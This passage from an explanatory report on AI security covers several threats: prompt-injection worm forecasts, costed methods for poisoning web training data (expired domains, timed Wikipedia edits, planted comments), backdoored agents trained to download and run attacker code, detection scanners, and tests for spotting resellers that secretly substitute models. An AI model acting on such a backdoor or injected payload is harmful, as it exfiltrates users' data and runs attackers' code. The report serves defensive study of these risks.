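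In the worked example, the first of these changes matters much more because it raises the value of an obedient agent. But automation also lowers *m*, the cost of turning stolen material into money. Rapid7, another security company, says AI has made it much easier for criminals to process stolen data at scale. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) likewise describes a move towards "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers, though this covers AI as a tool for attacks of all kinds.

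There are already a few signs of organisation. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that the security company Forcepoint found the same injection templates on several websites and took this as a sign of shared tools. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Google's forecast would look wrong if agents that can spend money became common and repeated searches using the same method still found mostly pranks and crude experiments. More attempts would support the forecast but would not show that the attacks make money.

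Miessler (2026), in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, expects a more sudden attack. He thinks attackers may have been collecting email addresses and other ways to reach assistants, and waiting until enough people connect AI to their messages. He considers such an attack very likely by late 2026 or early 2027, when he also expects open models to match GPT-6 or Fable 5. Attackers could then use unrestricted models to develop injections nobody has seen before. Each compromised assistant would send out its user's data and pass the payload to the user's contacts.

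Miessler's argument is weakest where it assumes that attackers will wait. He gives no evidence that anyone is holding such an attack back, and an attacker who waits may lose the chance to a rival or a security update. He recognises that dumping everyone's data at once would make people change their passwords within hours, whereas quiet use of stolen credentials could go unnoticed for months. An attacker who wants money should therefore prefer to use the credentials quietly. A mass dump would suit a government or anyone else who wants disruption, and Herley's argument about profit doesn't apply to them.

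A lack of attacks is consistent with attackers waiting, so Miessler's forecast needs a deadline. It would be fair to drop the forecast if most office workers had used agents to read and send their email for a couple of years and investigators had found neither a worm nor a large set of thefts that began with injected messages.

A simpler explanation for the small number of attacks so far, which Proofpoint labels as speculation, is that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. Rapid7's findings fit this explanation, because AI also makes the old methods easier, for instance by writing phishing messages and translating conversations with victims. Phishing also remained a common subject on the forums Bitsight studied, where mentions of it fell by only 8.5% while interest in agents grew.

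This view differs from Google's mainly on timing, since Proofpoint also expects more attackers to target agents as agents become more common. The strongest evidence against it would be established fraud groups moving to injection while phishing was still profitable, because that would mean they had found something that paid better. A few newcomers buying a $150 tool wouldn't show this.

Injections may also already succeed often without anyone reporting them, which would make every estimate based on known cases too low. Records can also overstate the harm. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, states that the two campaigns Zscaler found caused financial losses, but Zscaler's own report doesn't confirm any. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than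 the website asked for, so they may have come from earlier scams.

Anyone can check cryptocurrency payments, but for most other thefts the evidence would have to come from the logs of the agents involved. If companies that investigate break-ins routinely examined those logs and rarely found that a break-in began with an injection, it would be hard to believe that many attacks were succeeding unnoticed. The present counts would be far too low if investigators kept finding that thefts they had blamed on stolen passwords had begun with injections.

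## Can manipulation be planted in a model's training data?

An attacker can also add or change training data so that the trained model behaves as they want, which is called data poisoning. A prompt injection works only while the payload is in the context window. Poisoned data changes the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute every answer, so it can affect conversations that contain no planted text.

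One successful insertion can therefore reach every user of a model, and users of other models that developers build by training it further. To remove the behaviour, the developer has to train it away or retrain the model from scratch, because nobody can delete the text from a trained model as they could delete a web page.

An attacker who plants text in training data gives up most control over the attack. The next model may be months away, and the developer's filters may remove the text before training starts. The attacker also can't test the attack on a private account first, because the model doesn't exist yet.

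Poisoning can have three different aims:

- A false fact makes the model repeat a particular untrue claim, for example that a certain laboratory makes biological weapons.
- A general bias tilts its answers on a subject, for example towards one make of car.
- A backdoor is hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a certain trigger.

Planted false facts and biases usually have to compete with everything else the training data contains on the subject, but a backdoor with a unique trigger does not. Ordinary tests are also unlikely to include the trigger.

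### How web text becomes training data

Programs called crawlers follow links and save the pages they find. Many developers start with the crawled pages that Common Crawl releases each month. Software extracts the readable text from each page and discards menus and other clutter. Filters then remove duplicates, text in unwanted languages and text that looks like spam. Developers use the remaining text for pretraining, the first stage of training. Post-training, which turns the model into an assistant, uses smaller sets of examples that developers mostly choose themselves, so strangers can't plant text in them as easily.

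*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) first showed that an outsider could poison such large collections cheaply, and described two ways to insert the poisoned data. Earlier research had mostly assumed that the attacker could change the data and then studied the effects.

One way to plant manipulation in training data is to buy expired domains. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, from which each developer downloads the content later. Whoever buys an expired domain on such a list decides what developers will download from it. For $60, an attacker could have controlled about 40,000 of the captioned images in LAION-400M, or 0.01% of the dataset. With $1,000, the attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets.

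The other way is to change a Wikipedia article just before it is copied into one of the site's official downloads. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the software that makes the copies goes through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can time a change to be copied before an editor reverts it.

Carlini and colleagues didn't poison anyone's data, and they knew of no real attack of this kind. They proposed publishing a checksum for each file, so that developers can detect changes to its content, and copying Wikipedia at less predictable times. Six of the ten datasets adopted the checksums. Checksums don't help if the harmful text is already on a page when the crawler first saves it.

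Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied that case, using comments under web pages. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages in a sample from Common Crawl. They replaced these with planted comments in their own copies of the pages and ran the copies through the tools behind Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those then passed all the filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data is therefore

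$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned pages into the dataset, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages.

However, most of these attempts fail only because the page has no comments, which the attacker can see in advance. By the same figures, an attacker who posted only on pages with comments would need about 6,300 such pages. The real number is probably higher, because moderators and spam filters delete comments, and Graf and colleagues didn't test this on live sites. Other developers may also filter more strictly.

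Graf and colleagues found that automated advertisements don't reach the dataset, because they are loaded by scripts, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run.

### The 250-document study

Researchers used to describe the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. This made larger models look safer, because they train on more text and the same percentage would require more poisoned documents. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study described next.

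In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the success of a poisoning attack depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

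The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model tested, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

| Model | Poisoned documents | Share of training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 250 | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | 250 | 0.00016% |

If the number of poisoned documents needed stays about the same as models grow, an attacker doesn't have to publish more of them. A larger dataset also covers more of the web, which gives the attacker more places to plant them. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text.

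The planted behaviour was almost harmless. A user whose text contained the trigger would get gibberish and could see that something was wrong. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it straight after pretraining, without first training the model to act as an assistant.

The same pattern appeared with two other behaviours. When researchers continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the number of poisoned examples determined how well it learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also poisoned the later training of Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo so that a trigger made the models answer harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. This second attack is more dangerous, but it requires access to data that developers usually control.

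The 250-document result may not generalize to real attacks. Souly and colleagues put the documents directly into the training data, where no filter could remove them. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas the comments in the Dolma 3 tests averaged about 38 words, so 250 comments that survived filtering might have much less effect. The study also didn't test whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

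### Harmful behaviour and later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a far more dangerous behaviour. Their backdoor was meant to make an AI agent download and run a program from the attacker's server, and the attacker could change that program at any time. The researchers, several of them from Anthropic, trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that write computer commands. They poisoned only the pretraining data.

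They tried two kinds of trigger. One was a string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to plant where the agent reads it, as in a prompt injection. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name. Such paths could turn up in ordinary requests on that company's computers, so the attacker wouldn't have to plant anything once the model was in use.

The backdoor survived three stages of clean post-training with 0.1% of the training data poisoned. The researchers ran each test request 32 times and counted a success if the agent wrote the harmful command at least once. The 4-billion-parameter model did so for 92.7% of the requests containing a file path and 10.5% of those containing the rare string. These figures imply average single-run success rates of at least about 8% with a file path and 0.35% with the rare string, though the true rates may be much higher.

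Without a trigger, the agents almost never wrote the command. They also scored about as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tests, so a developer checking their general ability would not have noticed the poisoning.

The attack needed far more than 250 documents to work this well. The 0.1% share was about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues reduced the poison to 2,500 documents in a further test with the rare string, the agent wrote the command at least once for only 1.4% of requests. That result comes from a single training run, and the attack did slightly worse, at 0.8%, in a run with 20 times as much poison.

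Graf and colleagues got a very different result when they planted a general bias. They added short texts that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, then measured how often the model preferred the favoured company. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the data raised the rate measured after pretraining by 19 percentage points. Post-training on clean data reduced the increase to 2.6 points.

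| Planted behaviour, with 0.1% poison | Effect in the smallest model after post-training | Effect in the largest model after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for a company | +7.4 points (65 million parameters) | +2.6 points (1.3 billion) |
| Harmful command after a file path | 13.1% of requests (0.6 billion) | 92.7% (4 billion) |
| Harmful command after a rare string | 2.1% of requests (0.6 billion) | 10.5% (4 billion) |

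The backdoor became stronger as models grew, while the bias mostly faded, perhaps because ordinary post-training is unlikely to include the backdoor's trigger. Another possible reason is that the bias experiments repeated 40 short texts, whereas Hu and colleagues generated documents on thousands of topics. That variety seems to have helped, or at least the form of the documents did. Documents that described the harmful behaviour as a fact worked much better than imitation conversations, which reached only 3.2% with file paths in the 4-billion-parameter model.

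Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable, because the effect grew with model size throughout their tests. That is a reasonable worry, but their largest model is tiny by current standards. They also trained all three sizes on the same amount of text, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a larger model gets proportionally more clean data.

Developers can make poisoning harder by favouring trusted sources or, as *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes, by having another model rewrite the training text. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims, presumably because a good paraphrase preserves a text's claims. Restricting what an agent may do also helps, since a sandbox can stop a harmful command whether it comes from a web page or from the model's training.

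### Does the Pravda network shape chatbot answers?

Someone who owns websites can publish hundreds of thousands of pages without a moderator's approval. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network of about 150 websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that they republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Few people read them. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one site.

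In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, suggested that the network's real audience was AI models. Its researchers called this "LLM grooming" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. The following month NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots, tested on 15 of the network's false stories, repeated them 33% of the time.

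A chatbot can repeat such a story because it learned it from poisoned training data or because it found it planted on the web during a live search. NewsGuard's audit didn't distinguish between the two. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) mentions training data in its headline, but the NewsGuard passage it quotes refers to the chatbots' "retrieved data".

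Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested the claim again in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Britain and Switzerland, four times in each place, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Most of the answers that cited one treated the claim as unverified or disputed.

All 34 answers that cited Pravda came from narrow questions, which NewsGuard had used or the researchers had written to match obscure Pravda stories. None came from questions about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that a search finds mainly unreliable ones. They also criticise NewsGuard for not releasing all its questions and for counting some answers that had warned that a claim was disinformation.

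The 33% and the 5% can't be compared directly because they come from different questions, chatbots and counting rules. The reply is better evidence about how the chatbots came to cite Pravda, since a citation suggests that a search found the page. But it doesn't rule out a deliberate campaign. A propagandist could choose obscure subjects because nobody else covers them, and the chatbots would then cite those stories only in answer to narrow questions. Lawfare likewise treats data voids and deliberate manipulation as coexisting problems.

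Neither audit could show what the models had learned in training. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, looked at the training data instead. It found that Common Crawl had archived about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025, compared with 37 a year earlier. Developers who use Common Crawl therefore have access to these pages, though they may filter them out.

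DFRLab couldn't test whether any model had learned from these pages, because the model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, has training data that ends in December 2023. DFRLab instead tested older propaganda by giving the model the opening of an article and letting it continue. The model reproduced almost word for word an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times in 2023. It reproduced nothing from another Russian propaganda site, though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. A Chinese network's articles weren't in the archive because its pages load their text with scripts.

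The RT result is good evidence that state propaganda has entered the training data of a major model. It doesn't show that the model treats the article as true, because a model can continue a text it has memorised and still reject its claims when a user asks about them. DFRLab's claim that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future answers goes beyond its evidence. DFRLab cites the 250-document study in support, but the models in that study learned to respond to a unique trigger, not to believe a false claim that thousands of other documents contradict.

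A better test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with the Pravda pages and one without, and ask both the same questions with web search switched off. Only a developer or a well-funded research group could do that with a large model.

### Checking a finished model for backdoors

Someone who downloads a finished model usually can't inspect its training data, so any check has to work on the model itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner for this, based on three signs of a backdoor:

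- When the trigger is in the input, the model concentrates on it almost regardless of the rest, and its output becomes much more predictable.
- The model tends to reproduce fragments of the data that someone used to plant the backdoor, including the trigger.
- Parts of the trigger, or slightly altered versions, often work as well.

The scanner starts from the second sign. It prompts the model with the special markers of its chat format, which can make the model produce memorised text. It then looks for strings that recur in this text, scores them by how strongly they produce the three signs, and returns a ranked list of likely triggers. It doesn't need to know the trigger or the harmful behaviour in advance.

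*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. The scanner also found a working trigger in most but not all of six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code, where the output varies.

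The scanner needs the model's weights, so customers can't use it on a model they reach only through a company's service. Microsoft tested models of up to 14 billion parameters and warns that the scanner may miss some kinds of backdoor. It says it planted the backdoors by fine-tuning, a short additional round of training. A few hundred poisoned documents in a huge pretraining set might leave weaker traces.

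The scanner also depends on the model leaking its poisoned training data. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), Microsoft's paper on the scanner, reports that this often happens. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested for such leaks with a backdoor that responds to users who seem obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. This suggests that a trigger defined by meaning is harder to extract than a fixed string, although the test didn't run the whole scanner.

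Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers of that kind, such as the year being 2028, assuming that the defender already knew the harmful behaviour. Their methods found the triggers in toy examples but failed in more realistic ones. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) released about 800 backdoored models so that others can test detection under similar conditions.

Searching for a trigger can't detect poisoning that works without one. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) makes this point about models that have learned a general tendency to write insecure code, and it applies equally to political or commercial bias. The only way to find such poisoning is to test the behaviour directly, which requires some idea of what to look for.

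It may be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) describes a method in which the defender plants a few known backdoors. Inside the model, the unknown backdoor tends to group with the known ones, and further training then restores normal answers to all of their triggers. This cut the average attack success rate to 4.41% in tests. The researchers could measure that because they knew the hidden triggers, but an ordinary user couldn't check whether the removal had worked.

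### Backdoors that nobody can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, proves that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice. The proof relies on digital signatures, short codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify.

Suppose a bank pays a contractor to train a model that approves loans. The contractor adds a hidden check for a valid signature, encoded in small details of an application. The model approves any application with the signature and otherwise behaves normally. The bank could test millions of applications without finding one that sets off the backdoor, because it would have to forge a signature. This method works on any model, but it assumes that the bank can only send inputs and look at the answers.

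Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for certain learning methods, the backdoor stays undetectable even if the bank has the complete model and the training data. The contractor uses the agreed training method and data, and tampers only with the method's random numbers. The proof covers a specific family of simple models, not today's language models, and like most of cryptography it assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve.

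Someone who posts text on the web controls neither the code around the model nor the random numbers used in its training. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this fundamentally limits the backdoors such an attacker can plant. The attacker has a rule for which inputs are triggers, and the model can learn it only from the poisoned examples. If training succeeds, a defender with the model's weights and equally many examples, each marked as a trigger or not, could repeat the training and recover the rule. A rule too hard for the defender to learn this way would therefore also be too hard to plant.

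Kaneko's experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters are consistent with this. Both the attack and the defender's reconstruction worked when the secret rule was simple, but neither did better than chance when the rule was a hard cryptographic problem.

The argument rules out perfect secrecy, but it is little help to someone who doesn't know whether a backdoor exists, because that person has no examples of the trigger. Kaneko distinguishes recovering a rule from detecting that there is one. A developer who has kept the training data may be able to find the poisoned examples after an incident, but someone who only downloaded the model can't. A signature on the model file confirms who released it, but the developer may have signed it without knowing about the backdoor.

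## How can users check that a model is the one it claims to be?

Most users send questions to an online service without seeing the model file or its signature, so they have to trust the service to run the model it advertises. If the service secretly runs a different or altered model, which is called model substitution, users may get worse answers and lose protection against prompt injection. The same payloads succeed far more often on some models than on others, so a company that chose a model for its robustness would be much more vulnerable if its supplier switched to a weaker one.

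Checking a model involves three separate questions:

- Is a downloaded file the one that the publisher released?
- Does an online service run the model it advertises?
- Have hidden instructions changed the behaviour of a genuine model?

### Asking the model its name

Users can ask a model what it is, but it can answer only from its training and its context window, and whoever runs the service controls the context window. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several open models who they were, 500 times each. The answers named the developer and the model family, such as Google DeepMind and Gemma, but not the model's size. Direct questions about size or compression got reliable answers less than 5% of the time.

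They then gave models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba a system prompt that identified them as Meta's LLaMA. This made the name test much less accurate for all of them, although some models' answers occasionally contradicted the prompt. A dishonest service often wouldn't need a false prompt. For example, if it replaces a large Llama model with a small one, the correct answer to the name test is "Llama" for both.

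### Is a downloaded file genuine?

In 2023 the company Mithril Security showed how someone could pass off an altered model as a genuine one. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe editing the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. The edited model spread misinformation on one task but performed as before on others, so standard benchmarks didn't reveal the change. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under a name that imitated EleutherAI's.

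Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) calls this a proof of concept and a promotional stunt. The page had a warning that it wasn't the real EleutherAI, but no warning that the model contained false information. People downloaded it more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it. Huynh told Vice that most of these people probably knew about the change and wanted to study it. So the experiment shows that the deception was possible, but not that it fooled anyone.

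A hash can reveal this kind of change. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing a single digit of the file produces a completely different string. The user calculates the hash of the downloaded file and compares it with the one the publisher announced. If the two hashes match, the downloaded file is, for all practical purposes, identical to the publisher's.

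Comparing a file's hash with the announced hash is useless if the attacker supplied both. Someone who mistakes a fake account for EleutherAI's will find that the fake file matches the hash posted there. A digital signature on the hash helps, because anyone can check who signed it. An attacker who takes over a download page can replace the file and the hash, but can't produce the publisher's signature without the publisher's secret key.

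#### The model-signing standard

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) maintains a common format for these signatures and a free tool for making and checking them. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version in April 2025. It works with models of any format or size. It can also cover a whole collection of files, which is useful because a model usually comes with settings and other files that an attacker could alter instead of the weights.

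A publisher can sign a model with an ordinary key pair, a certificate or Sigstore, a service that links signatures to a login identity such as an email address. In the example in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, a user checking a model has to enter the identity they expect the signer to have. This matters because an attacker can produce a valid signature in their own name, so a user who checks only that a signature exists learns very little.

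NVIDIA is already adopting the standard for its model catalogue, according to HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop it. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, wants to go further and is working towards tamper-proof records of a model's metadata, which could include where the model came from as well as who released it (*Signing ML Artifacts*, 2025).

#### Names that change hands

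Many programs download a model by its name alone, which on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name, such as "ExampleLab/Translator". Unit 42's *Model Namespace Reuse* describes an attack on these programs. If ExampleLab deletes its account, Hugging Face makes the account name available again, and an attacker can register it and upload a malicious model called Translator. Any program that still uses the name "ExampleLab/Translator" will then download the attacker's model, which may also be able to run code on the user's computer.

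This attack doesn't require a break-in or a misspelt name. Unit 42 reported it to Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, but says the basic problem remains for anyone who downloads models by name. Anvilogic's *Namespace Recycling Leaves Thousands of AI Projects Vulnerable* (2025) points out that programs that download models this way often don't check the current owner or the "commit", an identifier for one exact version of the files. A program that specifies a commit will normally fail to find it in the attacker's copy, which is much safer than silently downloading different files.

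AI-Radar's *A Sophisticated Attack Undermines Trust in Public LLM Registries* reports that in 2026 someone on Hugging Face used a convincing name, "Open-OSS/privacy-filter", to imitate an official OpenAI release. The files infected numerous Windows computers with software that steals passwords and other data. The page showed about 244,000 downloads, but HiddenLayer, which investigated the case, suspects that the attackers inflated the number to make the release look popular. Users could have detected the imitation by checking the files for OpenAI's signature, but only if they knew that OpenAI signed such releases.

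### Comparing a service's answers with a trusted copy

Customers of an online service can't calculate a hash because they never receive the model file. But they can ask the service and a trusted copy of the model the same questions and compare the answers. Individual answers won't match, since models choose words partly at random, so customers have to compare how often the service and the trusted copy give each answer.

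Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for this:

1. The tester collects about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from the trusted copy, and the same number from the service.
2. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which the text is identical.
3. The tester compares the average agreement within each set with the average agreement between the two sets.

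The result can be written as

$$D = A_{TT} + A_{SS} - 2A_{TS}$$

where *A* is the average agreement between two answers. *T* stands for the trusted copy and *S* for the service. If both run the same model, an answer from one should agree with an answer from the other about as often as with another answer from its own set, so *D* is close to zero. To see whether *D* is larger than chance would produce, the tester can shuffle all the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate it. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a *D* as large as the original, the tester concludes that the service differs from the trusted copy.

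In simulations with about 250 answers from each side, the test detected changes such as compression a median of 77.4% of the time. Compression usually means quantization, which stores the model's weights less precisely to make the model cheaper to run.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services from nine companies in the summer of 2024, each offering one of four Llama models. Each audit cost less than $1. Eleven services, including all of Perplexity's, gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

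A company can fail a test without having substituted a different model, because it may have compressed the right one or made a mistake in the software that picks each word. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, also co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. The paper discloses this and says he did the work as a Stanford academic.

#### How a dishonest service can pass

Cai and colleagues tested this method and several others against a provider that is trying to avoid detection. They found quantization especially hard to detect. Classifiers in earlier work could tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models in the same series with about 80%. When Cai and colleagues used classifiers to distinguish original models from quantized ones, accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. Gao and colleagues' test also missed quantization in smaller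 models more than 80% of the time.

Checking whether a service's answers exactly match those of a local copy of the model doesn't work either. If the service lets users turn off the random choice of words, the answers should in theory be identical. But in 100 queries, Cai and colleagues never got an exact match between their own copies and commercial services, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

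Some services report the probability of each token, which gives a tester much more information than the text alone. But the tester needs a local copy of the model for comparison, which isn't available for closed models like Claude, and the service can stop reporting the probabilities.

### Unofficial resellers

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell access in every country, and some customers can't afford their prices. Unofficial resellers, sometimes called "shadow APIs", claim to offer the same models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the time the researchers wrote their paper.

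The researchers audited eight models from each of three popular resellers between September and December 2025, or 24 endpoints in all (an endpoint is one model offered by one service). They used LLMmap, a model fingerprinting tool that identifies a model from its answers. It sends a set of revealing questions and looks for the most similar model in a database.

At 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%), the best match was not the advertised model. Another three matched the advertised model but differed from it much more than the official service did.

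| Advertised model | Closest match | Reseller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open model | A and E |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model | H |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | A |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | H |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | A and E |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | A and H |
| DeepSeek-Chat | An earlier DeepSeek-V3 | A |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B, a small open model | H |

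Some of these matches look like fraud. Reseller H's supposed GPT-4o-mini resembled a small free model and did much worse on competition mathematics. On the science test GPQA Diamond, the two models score 44.6% and 42.9%, so a customer who tried only that test might not have noticed the difference.

Other matches are harder to explain as a way to save money. A reseller gains nothing obvious by supplying GPT-5 to people who paid for GPT-5-mini. At the two endpoints where GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, accuracy in competition mathematics was only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official service. A model as small as GLM-4-9B is very unlikely to score so close to GPT-5. LLMmap always returns the nearest model in its database, even when the match is poor, as it was here. The result is good evidence that these endpoints behaved differently from the official GPT-5, but weak evidence that they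 ran GLM-4-9B.

To measure the method's errors, Zhang and colleagues set up three honest endpoints and three dishonest ones. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest ones 3% of the time and missed 5% of the substitutions. Gao and colleagues' test wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, fewer than one of 24 honest endpoints would fail on average, so chance doesn't explain the 11 that failed. But six endpoints are a small sample, and real resellers may change prompts or settings in ways the test didn't cover.

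Even when a reseller provides the model it advertises, the model may perform worse than it does through the official service. In the audit, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three resellers. But on questions from a medical licensing exam, it scored about 37% through the resellers and 84% through Google's official service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had turned off or reduced the model's thinking to save money.

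The researchers found no sign that paying more helped, although 24 endpoints are too few to rule it out. The results also can't be applied to the other 14 resellers, because the researchers picked the three they tested for their popularity, accessibility and range of models.

### A cheaper test for current models

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a simpler test. The tester asks a model to pick from a short list of options, such as numbers, letters or colours. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each tends to pick different options. The tester asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the counts with 1,000 answers per question from the official service. The tester then runs a standard statistical test on each question and combines the five results so that a large difference on one question is enough to fail the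 service.

The researchers tried this on 16 current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, with each model posing as every other. For the four models they examined most closely, the test was right in more than 99.5% of audits on average. Each audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and collecting the official answers cost at most $0.96.

That accuracy figure barely reflects false alarms, because for each advertised model it is an average over 15 dishonest services and one honest one. The researchers set the test to fail an honest service about 5% of the time, and those errors would lower the average by only 0.3 percentage points.

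False alarms became much more common when the researchers kept the genuine model but altered its system prompt or settings. With minor changes, such as telling the model that it is a helpful assistant, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of audits. DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% with moderate changes, such as a request to answer in lower case. A reseller that adds a harmless system prompt could therefore fail the test while supplying the advertised model. The reported tests used different models as substitutes, so they don't show how well the method detects quantized copies of the same model.

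### Services that cheat only some of the time

A dishonest service can send only some of its requests to a cheaper model. If it picks 10% of requests at random, the formula for repeated attacks applies. A tester who sends 22 questions has a chance of 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%, of reaching the cheaper model at least once.

But the tester still has to recognise the cheaper model's answers. If they recognise only a quarter of them, 22 questions will expose the service about 43% of the time, and it will take 91 questions to get back to 90%. False alarms are an even bigger problem. If the tester mistakes 5% of genuine answers for the cheaper model's, 22 questions to a service that never uses the cheaper model will produce at least one false alarm 68% of the time.

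Tests therefore look at the overall pattern of answers, but this barely changes if the service substitutes a cheaper model for only a few requests. Suppose the genuine model picks the number 7 60% of the time and the cheaper one 20%. If the service uses the cheaper model for 10% of requests, 7 will come up 56% of the time. With 250 answers, chance typically shifts the result by about three percentage points, so a four-point difference is easy to miss. With 2,500 answers, chance shifts it by only about one point, and the difference is usually clear. In general, if the service substitutes the cheaper model a tenth as often, detecting it takes about 100 times as many answers.

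Cai and colleagues mixed answers from an original model and a quantized version. When 20% of the answers came from the quantized version, Gao and colleagues' test flagged the service about as often as it would flag an honest one. Miao and colleagues got better results with completely different models. In their simulations, when the cheaper model supplied half the answers, the estimate of its share was typically off by about six percentage points after 250 requests and by less than two after 2,500. They created these mixtures from stored answers and haven't yet tested the method on a live service that mixes models.

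The formula also assumes that the service chooses at random which requests go to the cheaper model. If it uses the cheaper model only at busy times, 22 questions sent at night may all reach the genuine one. A service might recognise the test and send those questions to the genuine model. Miao and colleagues' five questions would be easy to spot, since few customers ask for a random number 50 times. Gao and colleagues' test can use any prompts, so a company could use prompts from its ordinary work. Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating short checks every day or every few thousand requests, because a reseller can change models at any time.

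### Attestation and cryptographic proofs

Statistical tests work without the provider's help. With its cooperation, customers can get much stronger evidence.

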